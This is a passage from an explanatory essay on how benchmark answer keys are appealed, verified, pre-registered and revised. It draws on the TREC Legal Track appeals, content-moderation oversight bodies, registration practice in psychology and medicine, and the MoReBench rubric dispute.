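On prepay transactions, the appeals changed the order of the teams as well as their scores. Clearwell had ranked first, with Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop last. After the rulings, Waterloo ranked first and Clearwell third. On a request about football, the first-pass labels had fewer mistakes, and Waterloo's score rose only from 0.73 to 0.83.

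A few dozen labels caused most of the jump on prepay transactions. The organisers sampled 1,927 of the 562,971 messages that no team had submitted, so each sampled message stood for 292. Reviewers had labeled 72 of the sampled messages responsive, which implied that all the teams had missed about 21,000 responsive messages. After the appeals, only one sampled message counted as responsive, which reduced that estimate to 292. The estimated share of responsive messages that Waterloo had found therefore rose from 4% to 78%, although its submission had not changed.

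Those 72 labels had lowered every team's score, so Pittsburgh gained from the rulings without filing an appeal. Still, the teams that appealed most generally gained most. Hedin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of disagreements a team appealed and the share of its possible gain in F1 that it achieved. They caution that a team that understood well what the Topic Authority wanted would both search well and know which labels to appeal. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a weak team could have caught up by filing more appeals.

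### Overturn rates and error rates

The teams appealed only 6% of the labels, and the Topic Authorities reversed 89% of those. The teams presumably chose appeals they thought they could win, so the high overturn rate does not show that most of the key was wrong. The reversed labels made up 5.6% of the key. If the rulings were right, at least that share of the first-pass labels was wrong.

Grossman and Cormack estimate that the first-pass labels were about 95% accurate, assuming that teams mostly agreed with the labels they did not appeal. But a team could also have left a label alone because it was short of time or because the mistake was in its favour, so the true share of wrong labels could be higher.

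An overturn rate is weak evidence about the labels that nobody appealed. On a request about Enron's dealings with financial analysts, the Topic Authority reversed 50 of the 52 appealed labels, or 96%, one of the highest rates in the track. But Hedin and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusions from the scores on this request. One of the two teams had appealed nothing and the other very little, and nobody had challenged any of the 6,860 "non-responsive" labels.

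In the sampling tables for the analyst request, 55 sampled messages that no team had submitted still counted as responsive after the appeals. Each stood for about 250 messages, so together they account for roughly 13,900 of the estimated 15,700 responsive messages. On the other six requests, appeals reduced the number of such sampled messages from 226 to 19. If the reviewers on the analyst request made mistakes at a similar rate, most of those 13,900 messages are not actually responsive.

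Teams appeal labels that hurt them and keep quiet about those that give them undeserved credit. A rival that got the item right has a reason to appeal, so competition corrects some of these labels. But appeals, like discrepant resolution, miss errors that every team shares with the reviewer, because no team has a reason to object. If every team missed a relevant email and the reviewer labeled it non-responsive, the label stays and every team seems to have found a larger share of the relevant emails than it did.

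### Verifying a random sample instead

*Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposes that the authority check a random sample of the first-pass labels to estimate how many are wrong. The sample includes labels that no team wants to challenge, so the estimate doesn't depend on which labels teams have an interest in appealing.

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 documents responsive and 9,000 non-responsive. The authority checks 200 of each and finds 40 mistakes among the "responsive" labels (20%) and 4 among the "non-responsive" ones (2%). The estimated number of responsive documents is then

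1,000 × 0.80 + 9,000 × 0.02 = 980

The same evaluator can correct each team's score by estimating these error rates separately for the documents the team submitted and those it didn't.

The second term is the weak point because, with 4 mistakes in 200, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, or 50 to 450 overlooked documents. The sample also corrects only the 44 wrong labels that the authority happened to see, whereas the teams in 2009 found 2,652. An evaluator who can do both should use appeals to correct the key and a random sample to estimate its error rate.

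Evaluators can learn more from a small sample of second judgments by also considering how search systems rank the documents. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports a strong link between a document's rank and the chance that a second assessor will disagree with the first. A model fitted to 20 relevant and 20 irrelevant documents per topic, each judged twice, predicted how a second assessor would affect scores almost as well as one fitted to all the available second judgments. But the strength of the link varied a lot between topics, so an evaluator would have to estimate it again for each new topic.

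### The changes in 2010

The Legal Track adopted part of this idea the next year. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) reports that the organisers sent the Topic Authorities some unappealed messages, for example 200 on a request about oil and gas drilling, along with the appealed ones. They prioritised messages with two conflicting labels and those that reviewers had labeled relevant but no team had submitted. This selection targets likely mistakes, but the evaluator has to weight the results to estimate an overall error rate.

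Reviewers also labeled about a tenth of the messages twice, which gives a measure of error that doesn't depend on appeals. The two labels conflicted on 252 of 2,769 messages. If each message has one right answer, one label in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so at least 252 of the 5,538 labels (4.6%) were mistakes. Labels were much less consistent for "relevant" messages, which mattered most. Only 253 of the 502 messages labeled "relevant" at least once received that label both times. Both labels came from the same review firm, and possibly sometimes from the same person, so independent reviewers might have disagreed more.

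In 2010, the organisers also made the rulings blind. The written grounds that teams submitted in 2009 had helped Topic Authorities find the important passage in a long document. But some participants found them burdensome to write, and others worried that knowing the original label would influence the ruling. In 2010, teams only listed the documents they wanted reviewed, and the Topic Authority didn't learn the first-pass label, what the team wanted instead or whether anyone had appealed.

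Appeals then succeeded much less often, falling from 78% in 2009 (lower than Grossman and Cormack's 89%) to 38% in 2010, according to one later comparison. Without written grounds in 2010, the Topic Authorities may have overlooked decisive passages, or in 2009 they may have made reversals because of the grounds that they would not otherwise have made. The requests were also new, and professional firms did all the first-pass labeling in 2010 but only some of it in 2009, so blinding may explain only part of the drop. For a benchmark, the two-stage verdict described earlier is a reasonable compromise, with the written grounds withheld until the second stage.

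### Four habits from content moderation

Companies that moderate online posts also have thousands of people applying written rules to difficult cases, and they commonly use four checks that work for benchmarks too. Suppose an online marketplace bans weapon sales, and a seller lists a decorative sword.

In **double review**, two moderators judge the listing without seeing each other's decision. Their disagreements show the company which rules people apply inconsistently, even if no seller complains. The company can also add **test items**, listings whose correct answer its policy staff have already settled, and retrain moderators who get too many wrong. Moderators who are unsure can **escalate** the listing to a specialist in weapons policy. If moderators keep disagreeing about decorative swords, the company can **rewrite the policy**, perhaps to allow blades without a sharpened edge, and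 then recheck earlier listings.

Test items help find careless reviewers, but the people who write them can be wrong too. If several of the best reviewers miss the same item, the evaluator should recheck its answer before retraining anyone.

A benchmark's owners can rewrite the rule if the label represents their own written policy. If it represents Kansas law and reviewers keep disagreeing, the law itself may have a gap, and the owners can only clarify the question or record the item as divided.

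### The Oversight Board and the EU's dispute bodies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions on posts. Users must first appeal to Meta. The board then picks a few cases, favouring difficult ones likely to affect many other people. In 2022, users sent the board nearly 1.3 million appeals, and it published 12 full decisions, overturning Meta in nine.

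The overturn rates of 75% for Meta and 89% for the 2009 appeals can't show whose original decisions were better, because the cases were selected differently. Meta's rate comes from a dozen hard cases chosen for their importance, so it provides very little evidence of how often Meta is wrong about ordinary posts. In 2009, teams appealed labels they expected to get overturned, and the Topic Authority ruled on every appeal.

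Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a user who disputes a platform's decision can take it to any suitable dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the fee if it loses. The body must normally decide within 90 days, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Users mostly determine which cases are reviewed, so the cases come from people who knew they could complain and felt strongly enough to do so.

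Some of the reversals may not reflect a judgment about the post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, can decide for the user by default when a platform fails to send it the disputed content. The same problem could arise in a benchmark if the person who wrote a label doesn't answer an appeal. The evaluator should then have someone else defend the label, and should count the label as an error only after a ruling on its merits.

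### What a reasoned decision adds

One of the Oversight Board's first cases shows why publishing reasons is worthwhile. In 2020, a user in Brazil posted photographs on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms, some showing bare breasts. An automated system removed the post for nudity. After the board took the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide.

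In benchmark terms, Meta had already corrected the label, but the board still ruled on the case. It explained that Meta's rules allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness, and that the automated system had failed to recognise the context even though the images contained Portuguese text about breast cancer. Restoring one photograph would not have helped the next person with the same problem. The board recommended that Meta improve its detection of such text and tell users when automation had removed their posts.

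A written ruling on a label can do the same work. Take an invented benchmark on tenancy law, in which one item asks whether a tenant gave valid notice by email:

> The label for item 212 changes from "no" to "yes". The lease requires notice in writing, and the state's statute has counted email as writing since 2021. The label's author used the earlier version of the statute. This ruling covers every item in which a tenant gives notice by email under the current statute, but not text messages, which the statute excludes.

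A reader who sees only the new "yes" can't tell whether the old label was a typing mistake, the law changed, or the reviewer prefers a looser reading of "writing". With the ruling, other lawyers can check the statute and object if the reviewer has misread it, and the evaluator can see which other labels to review and how far the correction applies.

Reasons can also expose a mistake in a whole batch of labels. In 2009, the appeals on prepay transactions drew attention to one reviewer who had labeled 64% of a 501-document batch responsive, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches. Many of those documents concerned other requests instead, such as the one about football, so the reviewer had probably been looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests. The organisers dropped the whole batch, including the labels that nobody had appealed. Because they had assigned messages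 to batches at random, this made the sample smaller without biasing it.

### An appeal procedure for a benchmark

A legal or ethical benchmark could use the following procedure.

1. **Who may appeal.** The developer of any scored system may appeal, as may the author of a label and any outside reader who knows the subject. Each person declares any financial stake in the result. Outsiders matter because they can object to a label that every developer is happy with.

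2. **Equal access.** Every developer gets the same labels, guidance and time, and the evaluator sends the answer to any developer's question to all of them. In 2009, the organisers asked Topic Authorities not to volunteer to one team what had come up in talks with another. This protected each team's work but left them with different versions of the standard. In their reflections, published by the TREC Legal Track, the Topic Authorities recall appeals based on a crude "black and white" view of relevance that lacked refinements they had given to other teams. If nobody represents a system, perhaps because its developer is small or has lost interest, the evaluator appoints someone to file appeals for it.

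3. **A deadline.** Appeals close on a fixed date, perhaps four weeks after the labels go out, and the evaluator names the date by which rulings will be ready. This needs realistic planning, because one Topic Authority in 2009 had to rule on 967 documents. In three years of appeals, the track never had its final labels ready for its November conference.

4. **Written grounds, with a filter.** Each appeal names the fact or rule that makes the label wrong. Writing the grounds took effort in 2009, which probably discouraged weak appeals, but a developer can now have a language model write a plausible case against every label it missed. The adjudicators can therefore start with a random 30 of a developer's appeals. If very few succeed, the developer has to withdraw its weaker appeals before they read any more.

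5. **A check on unappealed labels.** The adjudicators also rule on a random sample of the labels that nobody appealed, including those that every system matched, without knowing which these are. The evaluator publishes the error rate in this sample beside the overturn rate. If the sample contains many mistakes, the evaluator reviews more labels before publishing a ranking.

6. **Published reasons.** Every ruling states the old and new label, the reason, and which other items it covers. Rulings that uphold a label need reasons too, or the next developer will file the same appeal.

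7. **Application to all similar items.** The evaluator searches the whole key for items that the ruling covers, corrects them, and rescores every system.

The second step creates a problem that the search teams didn't have, because developers who have seen an answer key can train the next model on it, deliberately or by accident. An evaluator can limit the damage by opening only half of the items to appeal, retiring them afterwards, and applying the rulings to similar items in the half that stays secret. Outsiders can't check whether the evaluator applied a ruling correctly to a secret item, so an independent reviewer should look at those changes.

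Developers may resist the last step because it can lower their scores. Suppose the ruling on item 212 covers 14 items about notice by email, and nine of them have the wrong label. The appealing developer's model gave answers that differed from four of the wrong labels and matched the other five. If the evaluator corrects only the four labels that the developer appealed, the model gains four points. If the evaluator corrects all nine, the model gains four points and loses five, so its score drops by one even though the developer was right about the law.

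## Writing the rules before the scores are known

A developer whose model loses a point because of a ruling may argue that the ruling should cover only the items the developer appealed. The evaluator can easily reject this argument if she published the rule about similar items before anyone had a score. Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of a study's design and analysis rules before seeing the results. Researchers usually file the plan with a registry such as the Open Science Framework, which dates it.

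Psychologists began writing their analysis rules in advance after many of their findings failed to replicate. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated a set of published experiments in 2015, 36% gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. One cause was that researchers could choose which data to exclude, which outcome to report and when to stop after seeing how each choice affected the result. An evaluator who decides how to treat disputed items after seeing the scores has the same freedom.

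### Three scores from one set of votes

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no questions about employment law, and a model matches the label on 80. For simplicity, assume those 80 labels are correct. Three lawyers review the other 20.

| Lawyers who side with the model | Items |
|---|---|
| All three | 4 |
| Two | 6 |
| One | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The evaluator can defend at least three rules for turning these votes into a score.

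| Rule | Argument for it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Change a label only if all three lawyers reject it. | A specialist wrote the label, so it should get the benefit of the doubt. | 84/100 = 84% |
| Follow the majority. | The panel's opinion is the best evidence available. | 90/100 = 90% |
| Drop the items that split the lawyers. | A question that divides experts has no clear answer. | 84/89 = 94% |

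If an employer has decided to use the model only if it scores above 90%, the choice of rule determines whether the employer uses it. Even an honest evaluator can choose badly, because someone who has seen all three scores and hopes the model does well may sincerely find the third argument the most convincing.

She can also change the score by choosing when to stop. Suppose most of the lawyers side with the model on seven of the first ten items and three of the last ten. If she stops after ten and assumes the rest would go the same way, the majority rule gives 94% instead of 90%. She could also replace a lawyer who seems too strict, exclude questions about bonuses as badly written, or decide that the labels stand for what courts usually do instead of what the statute says. With three decision rules and two options for each of these four choices, she has 48 ways to score the same answers, of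 which readers will normally see only one.

Such choices can even reverse a result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 defensible versions of an experiment on anchoring in language models. Depending on the version, the models seemed to have a strong human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias. Scoring choices alone can also change a ranking. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) rescored AI systems' existing predictions in different ways and found thirteen cases where two systems swapped places. Ten came from how the evaluator set the cut-off for counting a prediction. The other three came from switching between official versions of the answer key, and two of those were small enough to be due to chance.

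### A model protocol

The plan below is for an evaluator who will score three models on an invented benchmark. The benchmark has 600 yes-or-no questions on tenancy law in one US state and 200 on how landlords and tenants should treat each other. Asterisks mark the entries to settle first if she can't settle them all.

1. **Meaning of the labels.\*** On legal questions, the label is the answer that the state's statutes and published appeal decisions required on 1 January 2027. On ethical questions, it is the answer that most informed people would give after hearing the arguments on both sides. A different answer is an error unless the item counts as divided under entry 7.

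2. **Earlier use.** The evaluator tried four versions of the prompt on 50 of the questions, using two older models. To her knowledge, nobody has run the three models in this study on any of the questions.

3. **Model runs.** The appendix gives the exact version of each model, the full prompt and all settings. Each model answers each question once. If an answer isn't a clear yes or no, the evaluator repeats the question once and then counts a second unclear answer as wrong.

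4. **Items for review.\*** The panels review every item on which any model's answer differs from the label. They also review a random 200 of the items on which all three models match it. The state lottery numbers of 10 March, a week after the model runs, determine the random draw, so nobody can redraw the sample until it looks convenient.

5. **Adjudicators.\*** A university draws 12 housing lawyers by lot from the state bar's list. For the ethical questions, it draws six ethicists and six lay members, alternating between them. In each group, the first five people form the main panel and the next five form the second panel. The last two are reserves, who step in in the order drawn. Nobody who has worked for the models' developers may serve, and everyone earns the same hourly fee.

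6. **What they see.** The review is blinded, and nobody may use AI tools. Adjudicators answer first from the question and any legal materials, then again after reading a case for "yes" and a case for "no", each up to 100 words long. The second answer replaces the first only if it rests on a named fact or text that a colleague confirms.

7. **Decision rule.** If a question lacks a necessary fact, the evaluator completes it from the label's source and asks the panel and the models again, or else removes the item. The main panel then checks the facts and exchanges unsigned reasons. If all five members agree, their answer becomes the label. Otherwise the second panel votes without knowing about the first, and an answer with at least four votes becomes the label. A three-to-two split makes the item divided, and both answers are then acceptable.

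8. **Stopping point.\*** The panels take the items in random order and stop when they have judged them all, or on 30 June. Nobody calculates a corrected score before then. If time runs out, the finished items serve as a random sample of those selected.

9. **Published scores.** The main result for each model is its lower and upper score, without and with credit for divided items. The evaluator also publishes the score on the original key, every vote and reason, and the number of items planned, reviewed and removed.

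10. **Amendments.** Anyone who changes an entry records the date, the reason and what they knew about the results. If they had seen any verdicts, the evaluator reports the results with and without the change.

An amendment might look like this:

> Amendment 1, dated 14 April 2027, changes entry 6 to let adjudicators read the official commentary on the statute. Three of them asked for it in the first week. At the time of the amendment, the evaluator had seen 60 verdicts but had not calculated any scores. The panel will judge those 60 items again, and the report will include both sets of verdicts.

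The evaluator can use the margin-of-error formula given earlier to choose the number of agreed items. She could also publish most of the plan but give the secret questions only to a registry that keeps them private.

Readers have no good way to check the marked entries afterwards, because they can't recover the votes of lawyers the evaluator never asked, the verdicts on items she never sent them, or the answers the lawyers would have given under another standard. If she publishes every vote, anyone can recalculate the score under a different decision rule, as in the employment law example. The decision rule is still the next priority, because most readers will look only at the headline score.

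### Registration in medicine and AI research

Much of this plan is routine in medicine. Endpoint committees in drug trials work from written charters. When experts construct a reference standard, the FDA recommends that they ideally do so before anyone collects specimens. It also asks manufacturers to report how many people they planned to test, how many they tested, and how many they included in the final analysis or left out. Reporting the same counts for test items makes it much harder for an evaluator to quietly drop inconvenient ones.

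STARD has been a checklist for articles on the accuracy of medical tests since 2003. Authors using the 2015 version report whether the people applying the reference standard knew the new test's results, how the researchers handled unclear results, and where readers can find the registration and full protocol. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts the checklist for AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI keeps the core of the original and adds topics such as where the data came from and how people annotated it.

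STARD-AI would improve most reports on legal and ethical benchmarks, but it only guides how a finished study is reported. An evaluator who picked the majority rule after seeing the votes could still satisfy the checklist on that point by describing the rule accurately. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* adds that the checklist's length may discourage researchers and that its effect depends on whether journals and regulators adopt it.

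In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering the plan of an AI evaluation, which they divide into six phases. Evaluators file a time-stamped plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect data, and a final report at the end of the sixth that explains every departure from the plan. They can make the plan public or share it only with a trusted third party. Carro and colleagues think the protocol is a poor fit for very urgent, purely exploratory or routine evaluations, and most useful when the results will serve as evidence, for example in an audit.

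Vaccaro's template covers experiments in which AI models are the subjects. Researchers give the exact wording of their prompts, say how many versions they tried, and decide in advance what to do if AI judges disagree or refuse to answer. They can also register a plan in stages, with rules such as switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. An evaluator could use a staged plan to register a rule for setting the number of agreed items after a pilot, so that she can't pick whatever number suits her.

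Few evaluators seem to be doing any of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records on 635 benchmarks and found no link to a pre-registration for any of them. The records are incomplete, and only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching information card, so some evaluators may have registered plans that don't appear there. Those plans would still give readers little protection if readers can't find them.

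Registered rules for choosing between a label and a model are even harder to find. A partial example is *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent the abilities of AI. Its registered plan included a coding scale and a design for checking the codes against two people's judgments, and the published paper lists departures from the plan. However, the paper states only that the plan is older than the preprint, so the researchers may already have seen some results when they filed it.

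Amendments can also become numerous. Lu and colleagues published 147 of them, each with a time stamp and a one-line summary. They also disclose that they chose an important threshold, the margin within which two methods count as equivalent, after freezing the plan. Disclosing changes is much better than making them silently, but few readers will check 147 amendments. An evaluator with that many should separately list the ones that changed a score.

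### Broken plans in psychology and medicine

Registration seems to make a large difference when somebody enforces it. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) studied registered reports in psychology, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of registered reports, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

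Filing a plan alone offers weaker protection. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies with preregistration badges in *Psychological Science* against their registered plans. Only two had followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. The changes mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis. In a benchmark review, these correspond closely to the stopping point, dropped items and decision rule.

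Medicine has similar problems despite stricter rules. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. The trial reports contained an average of about five undeclared new outcomes each. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

Neither study concerns AI benchmarks, so the exact rates may not carry over. But many of these researchers departed from their plans without saying so, even though they knew that anyone could compare the plans with their articles. A benchmark's final report should therefore put each entry of the plan next to what the evaluator did, and someone outside the team should check the comparison before publication.

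### Mistakes found after registration

A fixed plan can leave an evaluator with a label she knows is wrong. Suppose the tenancy benchmark asks whether a landlord may wait 25 days before returning a deposit. The label is yes, and the panel upholds it. In July, after the review has closed, a reader shows that the legislature cut the limit from 30 days to 21 in December 2026. Any model that answered no was right but has lost a point.

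The evaluator should correct the label, publish both scores, and identify which one was registered. Carro and colleagues likewise accept departures from a plan if the evaluator explains them clearly. Correcting one item in 800 will hardly change the score, but correcting 60 could change it by several points. Readers would then have to choose between a registered score that they know contains mistakes and a corrected score that depends on which mistakes people happened to report. If most of the reports came from one developer, the corrected score could be more misleading than the registered one.

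The plan can reduce this problem with a rule for late corrections. For example, the evaluator could promise to correct any label that conflicts with the text of its source, check all similar items and rescore every model. The rule works well for a missed statute but is much less useful for a late objection that the panel weighed the arguments badly, because no text settles whether the objection is right.

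### Moral arguments nobody foresaw

Someone who thinks carefully about a moral question may notice a consideration that others missed. Suppose the question is whether a landlord may reject an applicant because she sued her last landlord, assuming the law allows it. The label is yes, on the grounds that landlords may choose whom to trust. Halfway through the review, an adjudicator argues that if landlords do this, other tenants will be afraid to enforce their rights. The rest of the panel finds this convincing.

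The protocol allows this because it specifies who votes and how, but not which reasons count. But the panel has already decided a dozen similar items without hearing the argument. The evaluator can keep those verdicts in the main result, have the panel judge the items again, and report the new verdicts as exploratory. Vaccaro recommends much the same for unexpected findings, followed by a new registered study to confirm them. The evaluator could run that study with questions she has held back and a new panel.

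This reply treats a moral argument like a surprising pattern in data. A pattern found after a long search may be due to chance, and researchers need new data to find out. But a moral argument is no weaker because someone thought of it late, and readers can judge it for themselves. The fresh panel can show whether other people find the argument persuasive, but not whether it is sound. The label "exploratory" may therefore lead readers to discount the review's most valuable result.

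Timing still matters because people search harder for arguments that defend an answer they like. The evaluator should therefore apply the new argument to agreed items as well as disputed ones. If the argument shows that the labels never represented the right thing, a registered score is of little use. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that registering a plan doesn't guarantee that a study measures what it is supposed to.

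### Testing in private before registering

A developer can run its model on a public benchmark, try several rules on the results, and register the one that gives the best score. John Horton and colleagues have argued that registration has little benefit when an experiment on an AI model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because researchers can try so many versions without anyone seeing. Vaccaro's template has researchers disclose their pilot runs. A dishonest developer can lie about those runs, although a false statement on the record is riskier than saying nothing.

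Human adjudication gives some protection because a developer has to pay for every extra panel. But the developer can still try new decision rules for free on the votes it already has, and if it uses AI adjudicators, it can try new panels almost as cheaply.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter remedy for studies that use AI to label data. Researchers register the whole analysis, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the analysis to that model. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for a new model was only about ten days.

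To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues gave AI models two tasks with known results. One was to identify AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. The other was to judge on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories, where neither day had a real advantage. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted how often a false finding disappeared with the next model. False findings disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second, or about 73% of the time on each. In their own registered test, six of seven disappeared. When they simulated a researcher who picks the most promising combination, the rate was still at least 60%.

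Chance may explain much of this. On the calorie task, a false finding meant that the AI chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. Coin flips would reach that level about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such findings would disappear on a second set of flips. The method still filtered out lucky results, but rerunning the analysis on new questions might have worked about as well.

The method also protects less against developers than against outside researchers. A company can test its next model long before releasing it, so the model may already exist when the company registers its rules. An independent evaluator can avoid this by writing the rules herself, but if the questions are public, the developer may still have practised on them.

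The best protection is to have an outside custodian hold back some of the questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies maintain such test sets and control access to them. Defense One (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a similar voluntary program, which gives models blind test data. The program begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a legal or ethical benchmark would need its own custodian.

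Even a good custodian can't keep the questions secret for long. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the custodian has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy, so it is safest to use each set for only one round of testing. Secrecy also prevents outside lawyers and ethicists from checking the labels. The custodian can solve this by publishing each set after use, but then needs money and experts to write the next one.

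## Revising an answer key after the scores are known

Few benchmarks have a registered plan, so when someone finds fault with the answer key, the scores are usually public already. Even a sound correction looks suspicious, because everyone can see whom it helps. The dispute over MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, is a good case study because both sides published their instructions and results in detail.

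### How philosophers wrote the MoReBench rubrics

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave AI models moral dilemmas and graded the considerations in the models' reasoning instead of their conclusions. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with a doctorate, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric has 20 to 49 criteria, with weights from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed every rubric and could add, reword or delete criteria, and the research team then checked the result.

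In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition notices that Alex, the team's most reliable climber, has early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would protect Alex, but the team would lose its only chance this season to collect medical data. The rubric has 20 criteria, whose weights add up to 51 if we ignore the minus signs. An answer earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and every negative one it avoids. Suppose an answer argues well for turning back but never mentions grant money, anyone's professional reputation, or the wish of Alex's friend Maya to carry on. It misses five criteria worth a total of 11 points, so it scores 40/51, or 78%.

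Whether it deserves to lose a fifth of its score depends on what belongs in a rubric, and the experts' instructions conflicted on that. Criteria were supposed to be general enough to appear in "most good responses", not just in one line of argument. But each was also supposed to be "highly specific" to the case, and "nice-to-have" details, which many good answers would presumably lack, were given a weight of +1.

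Chiu and colleagues tested the rubrics on 30 dilemmas. Six experts wrote deliberately weak, medium and strong essays of about 500 words on each, and five others wrote strong essays for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of strong essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which suggests that the rubrics don't favor one conclusion. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the rubrics distinguished bad reasoning from good but did not reliably distinguish medium from strong.

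Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a summary also called *MoReBench*, report that models satisfied over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harm but fewer than half of those about logically weighing the considerations. They conclude that models are "fundamentally undertrained" in this kind of deliberation. The summary comes from Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark and sells training data to AI developers, so the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

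### Rewriting 5,043 criteria

Zhu and Lazar argue that much of the apparent weakness comes from the rubrics. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against the rule about "most good responses". When a criterion failed, GPT-5.4 proposed a new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. This changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the same answers against the original and revised criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

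Some of the new wordings are clear improvements. In a dilemma about refusing medication, the original criterion required the answer to explain that refusal leaves the therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new version accepts any discussion of the practical effects of refusing, including effects on later treatment.

Other rewrites change what a criterion gives credit for. In a dilemma about someone who may have taken contaminated drugs, the original criterion gave credit for observing that calming techniques would help more if the person was having a panic attack. The new one gives credit for weighing the "limited role" of calming techniques against a possible emergency. That may be safer advice, but an answer could meet either criterion and fail the other.

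The table shows some of the scores, with ranks calculated from the full list.

| Model | Original key | Rewritten key | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.06 (1st) | 91.84 (1st) | 16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.42 (4th) | 89.54 (8th) | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.59 (6th) | 88.85 (10th) | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.24 (9th) | 89.88 (5th) | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.68 (10th) | 89.01 (9th) | 19.3 |
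| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.40 (13th) | 84.22 (13th) | 20.8 |

The top three and bottom three models kept their places, while six of the seven in between moved. These moves mean little, because only 1.4 points separate fourth place from eleventh on the rewritten key.

### The case for the rewrite

Zhu and Lazar applied a rule that was in the experts' instructions before their study began. They also checked every criterion, including those that the models already met, which avoided the inflation that comes from reviewing only a model's failures. The answers and the grader were the same before and after the key was revised, so the revision produced the whole gain. Both work at universities, not for a company whose model they scored.

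The revision shows little sign of favoring the models that worked on it. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points, but the models ranked just above and below it under the original key, MiMo V2 Pro and Gemma 3 4B, gained 19.0 and 19.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which approved the new wordings, gained less than average and fell four places.

Zhu and Lazar also compared pairs of criteria that made the same or nearly the same moral point, one written by an expert and the other by a model. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the expert's criterion required an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a large dog. The model's criterion only required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether the dorm was suitable. The same answer failed the expert's criterion and passed the model's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met 81.4% of the experts' criteria and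 89.4% of the models'.

The experts' own essays also support this. Zhu and Lazar write that nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad without a human comparison, and the strong essays provide a rough one. The formula in Chiu and colleagues' paper gives scores from −1 to 1. On that scale, the essays' scores of 0.53 and 0.55 mean that they earned about 77% of the available weight. If the scores are on the 0-to-100 scale described in the text, the essays earned only about 54%. Either way, trained philosophers trying to write a strong answer missed more than a fifth of the weight. The word limit probably explains some of this. But if most of these essays fail a criterion, it can hardly describe something that most good responses contain.

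Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in their own work. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* traces a large share of the low scores on their small benchmark to the required output format and the way they framed the task.

### The case against it

After the original scores were known, Zhu and Lazar chose which rule to enforce, and they corrected only the criteria that were too narrow. The instructions also said that a rubric should cover all the important considerations, and they found many gaps. In 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 cases where a model's rubric contained a point missing from the expert's, and 2,542 cases of the reverse. Adding the missing points to the experts' rubrics would also have brought them closer to the instructions, but it could have lowered the scores by giving answers more to cover.

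GPT-5.4 also checked only for criteria that were too narrow, not for ones that were too vague. The climbing rubric, for example, gives three points for weighing at least two competing values, which almost any answer to the dilemma would do. An evaluator who checked for both problems would have made some criteria harder to meet.

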